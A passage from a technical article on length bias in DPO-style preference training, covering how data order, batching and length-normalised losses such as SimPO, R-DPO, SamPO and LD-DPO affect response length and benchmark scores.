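The bias persists when the same order is repeated, because the weight swings between about −1.1 and +1.1 in every epoch and always finishes on the same side. A shuffled epoch at the end removes most of the bias, as does a smaller learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, one sorted epoch would leave a preference of only 50.7%.

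Grouping pairs of the same kind and presenting the groups in random order has a milder effect. If the pairs came in ten groups of ten, each containing only one kind of pair, the weight would typically end about three times as far from zero as after a full shuffle, but it would be as likely to favour shorter responses as longer ones.

This effect depends on the two halves of the data pushing the weight in opposite directions. If each half had contained an even mixture of pairs that push it up and pairs that push it down, the weight would have stayed near zero, even with all the short pairs in the first half and all the long ones in the second. Order matters only if the gradients vary systematically with position in the run. Sorting by length gap guarantees this for any feature that tracks length, while sorting by total length does so only if short and long pairs produce different gradients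 on average.

### Attacks that only change the order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, derived the same condition for gradient descent in general. For $N$ updates with learning rate $\eta$, the final parameters are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

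where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$. The first sum is the same in any order. The second multiplies the gradient of each earlier batch $k$ by the second derivatives of the later batch $j$, which describe how that batch's gradient changes as the parameters move. Only this part depends on the order, and it shrinks with the square of the learning rate. For the toy model with the shorter-chosen block first, it comes to +0.031 at a learning rate of 0.01, close to the actual final weight of 0.028. At 0.1 it gives +3.1 instead of +1.0, so the approximation gets the direction right but breaks down for large steps.

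The researchers used this term to design attacks on small classifiers. The attacker could not alter the training examples or their labels, only their order. To sort them, the attacker used loss estimates from a second model trained alongside the first. In one attack, the attacker reordered the batches but left their random contents unchanged. In another, the attacker sorted the individual examples, so each batch contained examples with similar losses. The table gives test accuracy when the order ran from low loss to high, which resembles an easy-to-hard curriculum repeated every epoch.

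| Dataset | No attack | Batches sorted | Individual examples sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 79.1% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 54.0% | 20.5% |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.9% | 90.4% | 59.3% |

The figures in the last column come from each run's best epoch, which was the first, before the attack began. Accuracy on the pictures then fell to little better than guessing. Sorting intact batches did much less damage and hardly affected the news classifier, which suggests that a batch's contents matter at least as much as its position. The CIFAR-10 model trained on sorted batches still reached 99.6% accuracy on its training data, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

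These results prove that order alone can ruin a model, but they don't show how often it will in practice. The attacker sorted examples by loss, which is closely related to the size of the gradient, while length is at most loosely related to it. The attacks also worked only when the learning rate was high enough, and it was 0.1 on all three datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their language models with a rate of 0.00001. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the models and optimisers differ, but a term that depends on the square of the learning rate should matter less when fine-tuning with a low rate.

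### Sorted data in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to imitate example responses, without comparing better and worse ones. In *Mitigating Training Imbalance in LLM Fine-Tuning via Selective Parameter Merging*, Ju, Ni and colleagues (2024) showed that the order of the training data can leave a model fine-tuned this way unevenly trained and make it perform worse. To counter this, they fine-tune several copies of the model on the data in different orders and merge the parameters. They did not measure the effect of ordering by length, but their finding about order in general makes such an effect more plausible.

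Li, Wang and colleagues compared sorted and shuffled data while testing ways to speed up training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open model for text and images, on four datasets. The next table shows the loss on held-out examples, where lower is better. The first three rows are for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the last is for one with 2 billion. "Grouped" is Hugging Face's method of sorting within shuffled chunks.

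| Dataset | Shuffled | Grouped | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (text conversations) | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.884 |
| LLaVA (conversations about images) | 1.055 | 1.059 | 1.178 |
| ShareGPT4o (long image descriptions) | 1.191 | 1.191 | 1.218 |
| MM-Mix (seven datasets combined) | 0.967 | 0.966 | 1.403 |

Sorting raised the loss on every dataset, by 2% to 45%, while grouping left it almost unchanged or slightly lower. The largest increase was on MM-Mix, which combines very short answers, such as text read from a sign, with long picture captions. Length largely indicates the task in this dataset, so sorting by length nearly sorts the examples by task. Gradients should vary most with position in the training order when the data is sorted that way.

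On LLaVA, the sorted model also answered in the expected form much less often. When the models had to write their answers to MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, the shuffled model scored 22.3% and the sorted one 5.5%. In a sample of 120 questions, the shuffled model replied with a single letter 75% of the time and the sorted one 9% of the time. When given a question about a painting, for which the correct answer was C, the sorted model asked what the subject of the painting was.

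Most of this was a failure to answer in the expected format. In a second set of runs, which trained only a small number of added parameters, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead of reading written answers. By that measure, the model trained on sorted data scored 56.4% and the one trained on shuffled data scored 55.8%, even though sorting had again raised the loss by 11%. A multiple-choice test scored this way would not have revealed the problem, much as MMLU scores barely reflected the collapse on Lu and colleagues' "short" subset.

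The LLaVA comparison did not isolate the effect of order, because the sorted run used 128 examples per update and the shuffled run used 64, so the sorted model received half as many updates. Batch size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the grouped run also used 128 and stayed close to the shuffled one. On ShareGPT4o, all three runs used 8 examples per update, and sorting still raised the loss, though only by 2%.

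Batching examples by length also changes how much each one counts. A fine-tuning loss usually averages over all the tokens in a batch. In a mixed batch with nine responses of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the long response gets more than half of the weight. When all the responses in a batch have the same length, they count equally, and each batch gets one update, so short responses gain influence. DPO normally averages over pairs, so it doesn't have this side effect.

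Another method in the comparison also sorts all examples from short to long before cutting them into batches, but its loss stayed close to the shuffled model's on all four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The paper doesn't mention any later shuffling for that method. Either the training code shuffled the batches at some other point, or an ascending order is not enough to cause the damage. The paper also describes the sorted run itself as "online length-grouped" in one place, so that run may not have been completely sorted.

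### Short responses first in reinforcement learning

Ordering by length helped in one reinforcement learning method. Ordinary training waits until a whole batch of responses is complete, so a few very long ones can leave most of the hardware idle. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts an update as soon as enough responses are complete. The short ones finish first, so the model trains on them first and then writes the remaining responses with its updated parameters. New prompts enter only after the model has trained on every prompt in the current group, so training moves from short responses to long ones and then starts again with the next group.

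On logic puzzles, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed about 41% fewer samples to reach the same score as with ordinary training. On maths problems, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than with ordinary training on five of six benchmarks after 600 updates. It solved 23.3% of the problems from AIME, a school competition, compared with 19.7% with ordinary training. On the easier GSM8K problems it scored lower, at 92.0% compared with 95.2%.

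The order may explain little of the gain. Ordinary training in the maths experiment made four updates from each set of responses, so by the fourth update the responses came from an outdated version of the model. SortedRL generated fresh responses for each update. When the researchers had a model generate all its responses first and sorted them only afterwards, it learned more slowly than with the full method, so sorting without fresh responses was not enough to produce the gain.

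In the same experiments, a model that always trained on the first responses to finish, without waiting for the rest of a group, soon stopped improving. Larger groups lengthen the run of similar responses. Performance degraded with groups of eight batches, and the model failed to improve with an unlimited group, where it only ever trained on short responses. These models lost part of the data as well as its random order, so their training was closer to selecting pairs by length than to only reordering the data. Another variant could resume unfinished responses after an update. On the logic puzzles, its responses became far longer and its performance never recovered. The researchers attribute this to the outdated parts of those responses, not their order.

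### Baselines that depend on the batch

Some methods compare each response with the rest of its batch, so grouping by length changes the comparison even if the batches come in random order. The algorithm in SortedRL's puzzle experiments subtracts the batch's average reward from each response's reward. A response with a reward of 0.6 therefore counts as a success in a batch that averages 0.5 and as a failure in one that averages 0.8. If short responses earn higher rewards, sorting makes a short response look worse than it would in a mixed batch. Zhang and colleagues suspect this effect contributed to their results.

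A similar issue should arise in KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. KTO compares the log-ratio of each response with a baseline that it estimates from the batch by matching each prompt with another prompt's response:

$$z = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

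Here $m$ is the batch size, and the last prompt is paired with the first response. Suppose training has given every token a log-ratio of +0.02. In a batch with equal numbers of 300-token and 100-token responses, the baseline is 4, so the long responses are 2 above it and the short ones 2 below. If the responses are instead grouped into batches by length, the baseline is 6 for the long responses and 2 for the short ones, so every response equals its baseline. Grouping would then cancel part of the effect of length. If the log-ratio were −0.02, the baseline would be zero in every batch and grouping would change nothing.

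If a response has about the same log-ratio after the wrong prompt as after its own, the formula implies that KTO's baseline would vary with length in this way. This is an inference, not a measured result. DPO has no such baseline because it compares each response only with the other response in its pair.

### Curricula for DPO and the missing experiment

Researchers who order preference pairs usually do so by difficulty. A typical DPO curriculum starts with pairs whose responses differ most in rated quality, since these are the easiest to tell apart, and then moves to closer ones. Some versions also consider how hard the prompt is. Researchers report better results with these curricula than with ordinary DPO, so a non-random order is not harmful in itself. Because better responses tend to be longer, pairs with a wide gap in quality may also have a wide gap in length, and such a curriculum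 could inadvertently sort partly by length.

Some DPO curricula also replace the reference model with the newly trained model after each stage, which changes the effect of ordering. This resets all log-ratios to zero, so the next stage starts with full-sized updates in either direction, whatever the model has already learned. In the toy case, with a reset between the two blocks, the weight would fall by 1.5 and then rise by 1.5, ending at zero.

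No published study appears to have trained a model with DPO, or a closely related method, on the same preference pairs once sorted by length and once shuffled. Collapse from ordering alone is therefore plausible but has not been tested in a controlled experiment. The best reason to take it seriously is that DPO destroyed much of a model's ability to follow instructions when trained on Lu and colleagues' "short" subset, in which the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one. A sort by length gap would begin with such pairs. It is unknown whether the model would collapse before it reached the first pair with a longer chosen response, or whether the later pairs would repair the damage.

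A decisive experiment would change only the order of the examples and keep the model, pairs, loss, batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule fixed. It would include runs sorted by total length and runs sorted by the length gap between the two responses, each in both ascending and descending order. It would also include a run that groups pairs of similar length into batches and presents the batches in random order. Several shuffled runs with different random seeds would show how much results vary by chance. At least one sorted run should use a constant learning rate, because decay can hide or reverse the influence of the last examples.

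Which runs failed would then show the cause. If only the runs sorted by length gap failed, the cause would be long stretches of pairs that all favour longer responses or all favour shorter ones. If both sorts by total length failed but randomly ordered batches of similar length did not, the cause would be the gradual change in length over the whole run. If the randomly ordered batches failed too, the cause would be the contents of the batches. A run sorted by something unrelated to length, such as prompt topic, would show whether any systematic order does similar harm.

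The researchers would also have to test the models during training, because a model could break down halfway through and recover by the end. They should evaluate the models' written answers, response length and instruction following as well as ranking accuracy. Training each damaged model for one more epoch on shuffled data would show whether the harm is permanent. The toy model mostly recovers, but a language model that has begun to repeat a single token may not recover as easily.

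### Checks for a training run

The first check is the order in which the model receives the data. For every batch, a script can record the average response length, the average length gap and the share of pairs with a longer chosen response. Plotted against the update number, all three should fluctuate around a constant level. A trend means that the data are sorted, even if shuffling is turned on in the settings. This can happen by accident if someone saved the file in sorted order, or if a program that streams the data shuffles only a small buffer at a time. For example, shuffling a sorted file of 60,000 pairs with a buffer of 1,000 leaves it almost as sorted as it was.

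If grouping examples by length reduces padding enough to be worthwhile, the batches should be reshuffled every epoch. Grouping preference pairs by total length is safer than grouping them by the length of the chosen response, because each batch then contains both pairs that favour the longer response and pairs that favour the shorter one. For KTO and other methods with a batch baseline, the baseline should also be recorded separately for short and long batches as a check.

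Loss on held-out pairs is more informative when calculated separately for short and long responses, because a model that has just trained on one end of the length range may do well there and badly at the other. At each checkpoint, the model should also answer a fixed set of prompts, including some that ask for a single letter or a set number of words. If anything looks wrong, a short run with the same settings and shuffled data is the quickest way to find out whether the order caused it.

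## Length-normalised and length-regularised objectives

Shuffling the data does not help if a model can lower the loss by making every token in both responses more or less probable. DPO's margin has a separation part, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two responses, and a drift part, which is the length gap multiplied by the shift in log-probability that all their tokens share. Most of the losses proposed against length bias try to remove or offset the drift part. Some equalise the weight of each response, some the number of tokens compared, and others the reward after a length penalty.

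For the earlier pair of 300- and 100-token responses, with $\beta=0.1$ and a log-ratio of +0.02 for every token, DPO's margin was +0.4 when the longer response was chosen and −0.4 when the shorter one was.

### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO divides the log-ratio of each response by its number of tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

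Both responses in the example average +0.02 per token, so the margin is zero whichever is chosen. But averaging also shrinks the margins that reflect real learning. If chosen tokens have a log-ratio of +0.02 and rejected ones −0.02, DPO's margin is 0.8 and the averaged margin is 0.004. To restore the scale, $\beta$ has to be multiplied by roughly the length of a typical response, here from 0.1 to 20. Keeping DPO's usual $\beta$ would require a very large change per token to reach the same margin, and Li and colleagues saw models collapse under this condition.

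Lu and colleagues tested a version that rescales itself. It multiplies the difference between the two averages by the mean length of the pair, so the margin becomes

$$\beta\,\frac{T_w+T_l}{2}\,(a-b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average log-ratios per token in the chosen and rejected response. This is exactly the separation part of DPO's margin with the drift part deleted. For two responses of equal length, the loss is identical to DPO's.

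Giving responses equal weight makes each token in a shorter response count for more. In the rescaled loss, each token of the 100-token response has a weight of 2 and each token of the 300-token response a weight of about 0.67. A 20-token sentence containing the decisive mistake makes up a fifth of the short response's score but only a fifteenth of the long one's. With a fixed $\beta$, tokens in a pair of brief answers also count for more than tokens in a pair of essays.

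Averaging also breaks the link with DPO's derivation, which assumes that the penalty for leaving the reference model is equally strong for every response. Dividing by length amounts to a penalty of strength $\beta/T$. Solving that version of the reinforcement learning problem for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right]+C(x)$$

The constant $C(x)$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in DPO, but the extra $\beta/T$ term doesn't. With $\beta=20$, this term is 0.07 for the long response and 0.20 for the short one. Length-normalised DPO leaves out this difference.

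The weaker penalty on long responses has a larger effect. If both responses score 0.2 above $C(x)$, the ideal model makes the 300-token response about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does and leaves the probability of the 100-token response unchanged. If both score well below $C(x)$, the probability of the long response falls further. So a loss meant to neutralise length gives the model more freedom to write long responses either more or less often.

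### Dropping the reference model

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, averages the log-probability itself instead of the log-ratio and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Training then needs only one model in memory. With Liu and colleagues' settings of $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the expression inside the sigmoid reaches zero only when the chosen response's log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's.

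Without a reference model, the two responses in a pair can start with different rewards. Gupta and colleagues found that average log-probability tended to rise with length under two base models. Suppose the starting model gives the tokens of the long response an average log-probability of −0.6 and those of the short one −0.8. In SimPO with β = 2 and a target margin of 1, the long response's reward starts 0.4 higher, so the pair has a weight of 0.65 if the long response is chosen and 0.80 if the short one is. DPO would start with a weight of 0.5 in both cases. Averaging therefore removes the direct dependence on the number of tokens, but length still affects the reward because tokens in long responses tend to be easier to predict. In this example, pairs with a short chosen response get more weight, which may partly explain why SimPO sometimes produces very brief output.

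### The argument for averaging

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, offers a justification for averaging that doesn't start from DPO. It concerns preference data that another model labelled. Such models tend to favour longer responses, so she writes the labelling model's score as length times an underlying quality per token:

$$r_{\text{LM}}(x,y)=T\,r^\star(x,y)$$

The aim is to train a model on $r^\star$ rather than $r_{\text{LM}}$. Here $r^\star$ is the trained model's average log-probability per token. Putting the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' averages into the usual loss gives SimPO's loss without the constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

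The "infinity" in the title refers to responses that never end. A language model can give a little probability to each of very many endless strings, and DPO's normalising constant may then not exist unless responses have a maximum length or the reward decays as they get longer. An average is still meaningful for an endless sequence, so some reinforcement learning methods maximise average reward in tasks with no natural end.

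The weak step is the one from $r^\star$ to the loss. If $r_{\text{LM}}=T\,r^\star$ and $r^\star=\log\pi^*/T$, then $r_{\text{LM}}=\log\pi^*$, so the loss that correctly describes the labelling model's choices uses the plain sum of log-probabilities. The averaged loss treats those choices as if $r^\star$ had produced them. For example, if a 300-token response has a quality of 0.004 per token and a 100-token response has 0.008, the labelling model scores them 1.2 and 0.8 and prefers the longer one 60% of the time. A model trained on this pair with the averaged loss learns to give the longer response the higher average log-probability, even though its $r^\star$ is lower.

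Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy, explains that she worked backwards from length normalisation, and sees no reason to think that $r^\star$ obeys the Bradley-Terry model. A simpler argument for averaging is that it cancels an equal shift of every token, but it does not protect against labels that favour length.

### A penalty on the length gap

R-DPO, the method that Park and colleagues proposed, leaves the sum over tokens alone and charges for length instead. It subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for every token. Repeating DPO's derivation with the reward $r(x,y)-\lambda T$ gives

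$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda\,(T_w-T_l)\big)$$

where $m$ is DPO's ordinary margin. The plus sign looks wrong at first, since it favours pairs with a longer chosen response. What it does is give those pairs a head start, so the model has less to learn from them. With $\lambda=0.002$ and a length gap of 200, the head start is 0.4. At the first step of training, the pair has a weight of 0.40 if the long response is the chosen one and 0.60 if the short one is.

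In the toy model that can only shift every token's log-ratio by the same amount, the penalty lowers the best shift by $\lambda/\beta$. If the longer response is the chosen one in 65% of pairs, the best shift under DPO is about +0.03 per token, and $\lambda=0.003$ would cancel it. Unlike averaging, then, R-DPO can offset a length bias in the labels, but it can also overshoot. Liu and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05. If length is counted in tokens, this moves the toy model's best shift to about −0.47 per token. It also gives the example pair a head start of 10 and a weight close to zero if its chosen response is the long one.

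The effect was much smaller in real training. In those experiments, R-DPO shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 318 tokens, slightly below the starting model's 326, without reducing their quality. A real model can satisfy the loss by separating good responses from bad ones, and most pairs differ in length by less than 200 tokens. The calculation still shows how sensitive the method is to $\lambda$, whose right value depends on the typical length gap and on how biased the labels are.

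R-DPO can also be run iteratively. The model generates new responses after each round, a reward model labels them, and the next round applies the same penalty to the new pairs. This lets the developer adjust $\lambda$ as response lengths change, but it brings back the reward model and any length bias it has.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

SamPO draws tokens at random from the longer response until it has as many as the shorter one, and sums only those log-ratios. If $T_m$ is the shorter length and $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions, the margin is

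$$\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})},\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=T_m$$

In the example, sampling leaves 100 tokens in each response, and the margin is zero. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because an average smooths away the differences between tokens. Over many draws, however, both methods give tokens the same relative weights. Each token of the 300-token response is drawn a third of the time, so on average it has a third of the weight of a token in the short response. Unlike averaging, sampling adds noise. If the log-ratios within the long response have a standard deviation of 0.5, the random choice of tokens typically moves the margin by about 0.4.

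POET (prefix-oriented equal-length training) keeps the first $T_m$ tokens of each response and discards the rest. This adds no sampling noise and gives every remaining token the same weight. However, the loss never includes the last 200 tokens of the long response. If a maths solution goes wrong at token 250, truncation removes the error that led to its rejection.

LD-DPO makes a compromise between DPO and truncation. It raises the probability of each token beyond the shorter length to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the same discount applies to the reference model, and $\rho_t$ is the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, the score of a response becomes

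$$\beta\Big(\sum_{t\le T_m}\rho_t+\alpha\sum_{t>T_m}\rho_t\Big)$$

The objective reduces to DPO when $\alpha=1$ and to truncation when $\alpha=0$. When $\alpha=0.5$, the long response counts as 200 tokens, and the spurious margin in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

The table shows the number inside the sigmoid for each loss on the example, first when the long response is chosen and then when the short one is, with $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.002$ and $\alpha=0.5$. "Drift only" means every token has a log-ratio of +0.02, and "separation only" means chosen tokens have +0.02 and rejected tokens have −0.02.

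| Loss | Drift only | Separation only | Weight of a token in the long response, relative to the short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.4 / −0.4 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1 |
| Rescaled average | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1/3 |
| R-DPO | +0.8 / −0.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 1 |
| SamPO | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1/3 on average |
| LD-DPO | +0.2 / −0.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1, then 0.5 after token 100 |
| POET | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1, then 0 after token 100 |

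R-DPO looks worst under positive drift because it works by penalising that drift. Its margin would be zero in both directions at a drift of −0.02. SamPO and POET have only half of DPO's margin under pure separation because they compare fewer tokens.

The preference labels still affect length under all of these losses, because every comparison includes the shorter response's end-of-sequence token. If the longer response is the chosen one, even POET and SamPO make the model less likely to stop where the shorter one ended.

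### Win rates with their lengths

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user prompts where a judge rates each response against one from an older version of GPT-4. The paper's own method, AttentionPO, prompts the starting model to choose the better response in a pair and measures how much that choice draws on each token. Tokens that matter more to the choice get more weight in the DPO loss. The table gives win rates and average response lengths for two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned only on example conversations and the other Meta's finished Instruct model.

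| Training | Fine-tuned: win rate | Fine-tuned: tokens | Instruct: win rate | Instruct: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 1,254 | 37.6% | 580 |
| DPO | 38.5% | 921 | 54.0% | 533 |
| R-DPO | 28.7% | 731 | 55.0% | 524 |
| SimPO | 47.0% | 796 | 54.9% | 505 |
| AttentionPO | 49.7% | 1,157 | 52.1% | 553 |

For the fine-tuned model, R-DPO's responses were 190 tokens shorter than DPO's, but its win rate was 10 points lower. SimPO's responses were 125 tokens shorter than DPO's, and its win rate was more than 8 points higher. Someone who compared only the lengths would choose R-DPO. For the Instruct model, the three methods had similar win rates. When the researchers repeated the evaluation three times, DPO averaged 55.3%, R-DPO 54.2% and SimPO 55.9%, with margins of error of 1 to 2 points. SimPO's responses were about 5% shorter than DPO's.

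On the fine-tuned model, AttentionPO's responses were 45% longer than SimPO's, and its win rate was less than 3 points higher. We can't tell how much of that lead a judge's preference for longer responses would explain. Huang and colleagues conclude that verbosity doesn't explain AttentionPO's gains, since its responses are no longer than those of the starting model or the other methods, but their figures don't support the claim about the other methods.

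DPO also shortened responses in both columns, contrary to its pattern on other benchmarks. The training data explain some of this for the Instruct model, whose chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 357 tokens against 366. For the fine-tuned model, the chosen responses were longer, at 269 tokens against 235, so the labels can't explain the shortening. Before training, that model's responses averaged 1,254 tokens and its win rate was under 10%, so they may have included a lot of rambling that any preference training would reduce.

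The DPO, R-DPO and SimPO models in this table came from SimPO's developers, who had tuned each method's settings separately. The comparison is therefore fairer than most, but it includes only one trained model per method. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. SimPO had the second-best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but on MT-Bench, where a judge scores answers in short conversations from 1 to 10, it lowered the Instruct model's score from 6.78 to 6.51, the worst result of the 13 methods tested.

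The same paper contains a more direct test of averaging. AttentionPO multiplies its token weights, which add up to 1, by the response length, so the total weight still grows with length. In the 300/100 example, a uniform drift would produce the same spurious margin as in DPO. Removing the multiplier gives a length-normalised version of the same loss. To compensate, the researchers raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2, a 400-fold increase that is close to the factor of about 360 implied by the average response length.

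| AttentionPO on the Instruct model | With the length multiplier | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, ordinary win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |

Normalising slightly improved results on the one measure that corrects for length and worsened them on the other three. Huang and colleagues suspect that the declines come from changing the objective to maximise reward per token instead of total reward. Shorter responses could also explain them, since a judge that favours longer responses would give these lower scores, but the paper gives no lengths for this variant. The drop of more than 7 points on Arena-Hard is too large to dismiss, but the loss function used here weights tokens unequally, so the result doesn't prove that normalising would hurt ordinary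 DPO as much.

Older comparisons give a less consistent picture. Two teams trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled win rates throughout.

| Training | Liu and colleagues: win rate | Tokens | Lu and colleagues: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 326 | 22.9% | 421 |
| DPO | 40.2% | 393 | 23.2% | 422 |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 318 | 27.4% | 377 |
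| SimPO | 39.1% | 374 | 31.3% | 375 |
| SamPO | 40.8% | 368 | 32.0% | 375 |
| LD-DPO | 44.0% | 308 | not tested | not tested |

Both columns include the same untrained model, but its win rates differ by 15 points, so results can be compared only within a column. SimPO is 1 point worse than DPO in one set of runs and 8 points better in the other. Each team found its own method to be the best. Liu and colleagues tried up to ten values of $\alpha$ for LD-DPO and reported the best result, but used only one setting for each competing method, which probably explains some of LD-DPO's lead.

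Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 shortened responses considerably. Lowering it further barely shortened them and worsened the scores, which is indirect evidence against truncating completely. The best values for the three Instruct models were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so the tokens beyond the shorter response's length seem to carry useful information. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, discounting only chosen responses cut the average length from 393 to 352 tokens, discounting only rejected ones cut it to 351, and discounting both cut it to 308. The result for rejected responses is surprising because discounting them weakens the pressure against long text. A possible explanation is that tokens had generally become less probable, as often happens in DPO. Long rejected responses would then have inflated the margin, and discounting them would give more weight to pairs whose chosen response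 is the shorter one.

The remedies had different effects when Lu and colleagues applied them to Tulu2-13B-SFT, whose responses on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 262 tokens before training. After training with DPO, responses averaged 372 tokens, with a length-controlled win rate of 15.0%. The figures were 339 tokens and 17.6% with SamPO, 283 tokens and 14.5% with the rescaled average, and 250 tokens and 13.4% with the penalty. (The paper's tables call the penalty "Length-normed DPO", but it is R-DPO, which does no averaging.) SimPO lowered the model's win rate below its starting value and its accuracy on school maths from 40.6% to 29.6%.

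On dialogues, SamPO's responses averaged 113 tokens against DPO's 250, and they beat the starting model's 83% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, SamPO's responses were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54, so removing the drift from the loss can evidently make responses either shorter or longer. SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens and won only a third of their comparisons. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

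The best evidence for SamPO comes from human annotators rather than a judge model. Thirty annotators marked responses from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect in reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play. On average, 78% of responses were acceptable after SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% before either kind of training. The largest gain over DPO was in logical reasoning, where 84% were acceptable after SamPO and 73% after DPO. The results don't include response lengths, so they are better evidence of quality than of how well SamPO controls verbosity.

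### Length control in recent models

Developers can also change the data instead of the loss. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Instruct versions answer without writing out their reasoning first, and the developers wanted them to be concise. They observed that the usual ways of making preference data encourage verbosity, so they adjusted the data to reduce its length bias.

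Many of the pairs didn't need a rater because a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. This avoids a judge's preference for long responses, but if the larger model usually writes more, length still predicts the label just as well as it would with a biased rater. The developers combined these pairs with others that GPT-4.1 had judged and with multi-turn conversations.

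DPO on this data raised the 32-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2% to 69.7% and its score on a set of harder maths problems from 74.4% to 86.6%. Some other scores fell, including a safety score that went from 92.1 to 88.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the maths score to 93.4% but lowered the win rate to 59.8%. The DPO results show that a model trained to be brief can still make large gains from DPO. However, none of these changes isolates how much length control hurt performance, because each reflects everything in that stage of training. Measuring that would require comparing two DPO runs that differ only in the length intervention.

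There is some reason to avoid a length penalty for mathematics and code. The Ling team found that plain DPO did better than length-regularised DPO on these tasks. A plausible explanation is that the extra tokens are often steps of working, and a per-token penalty applies equally to a necessary step and a polite opening. SamPO's results on logical reasoning suggest that the problem is penalising length rather than correcting for it in general, although the two findings come from different models.

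Other developers of mathematical models do not appear to use these losses. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) list the later training stages of their one-billion-parameter model as learning from filtered solutions written by other models, further fine-tuning on its weak areas, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. None of these stages compares a chosen response with a rejected one. If the reward depends only on correctness, a long wrong answer earns no more than a short wrong one. The model can still learn to write more if longer reasoning is more often correct, but then the extra length helps it reach correct answers.

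### Matching the remedy to the cause

Averaging, SamPO and LD-DPO are most useful when the drift is large, which a developer can check by recording the average log-ratio per token for chosen and rejected responses. If it stays near zero, these methods have little to correct. If it is strongly negative and many chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones, there is good reason to use them, because SamPO prevented a collapse under those conditions. Of the two ways to average, rescaling by the length of each pair is safer because $\beta$ keeps its usual meaning. None of these methods corrects biased labels.

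R-DPO suits the opposite case, in which the labels favour length by more than quality justifies and the developer can't relabel them. The developer should set the penalty from the typical length gap in the data, starting low. The penalty applies to every prompt alike, so it will shorten a sourdough recipe as well as a padded answer about potassium. This makes R-DPO a poor choice for data in which the longer responses are longer because they include the working.

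POET suits data in which the better response is recognisable early, for example from its tone or from whether it addresses the question. SimPO is worth considering when memory is limited or when its settings have already worked on a similar model. It needs closer monitoring than the others, including regular samples of the model's output, because it has no reference model to anchor it and has produced both very good and very bad results on the same kind of data.

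When the cause is unclear, the rescaled average is also a good loss for testing whether DPO's sum over tokens is responsible. It can use the same $\beta$ as DPO and equals the DPO loss on pairs whose responses are equally long, so any difference between the two trained models must come from pairs whose responses differ in length.

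## Length-controlled evaluation

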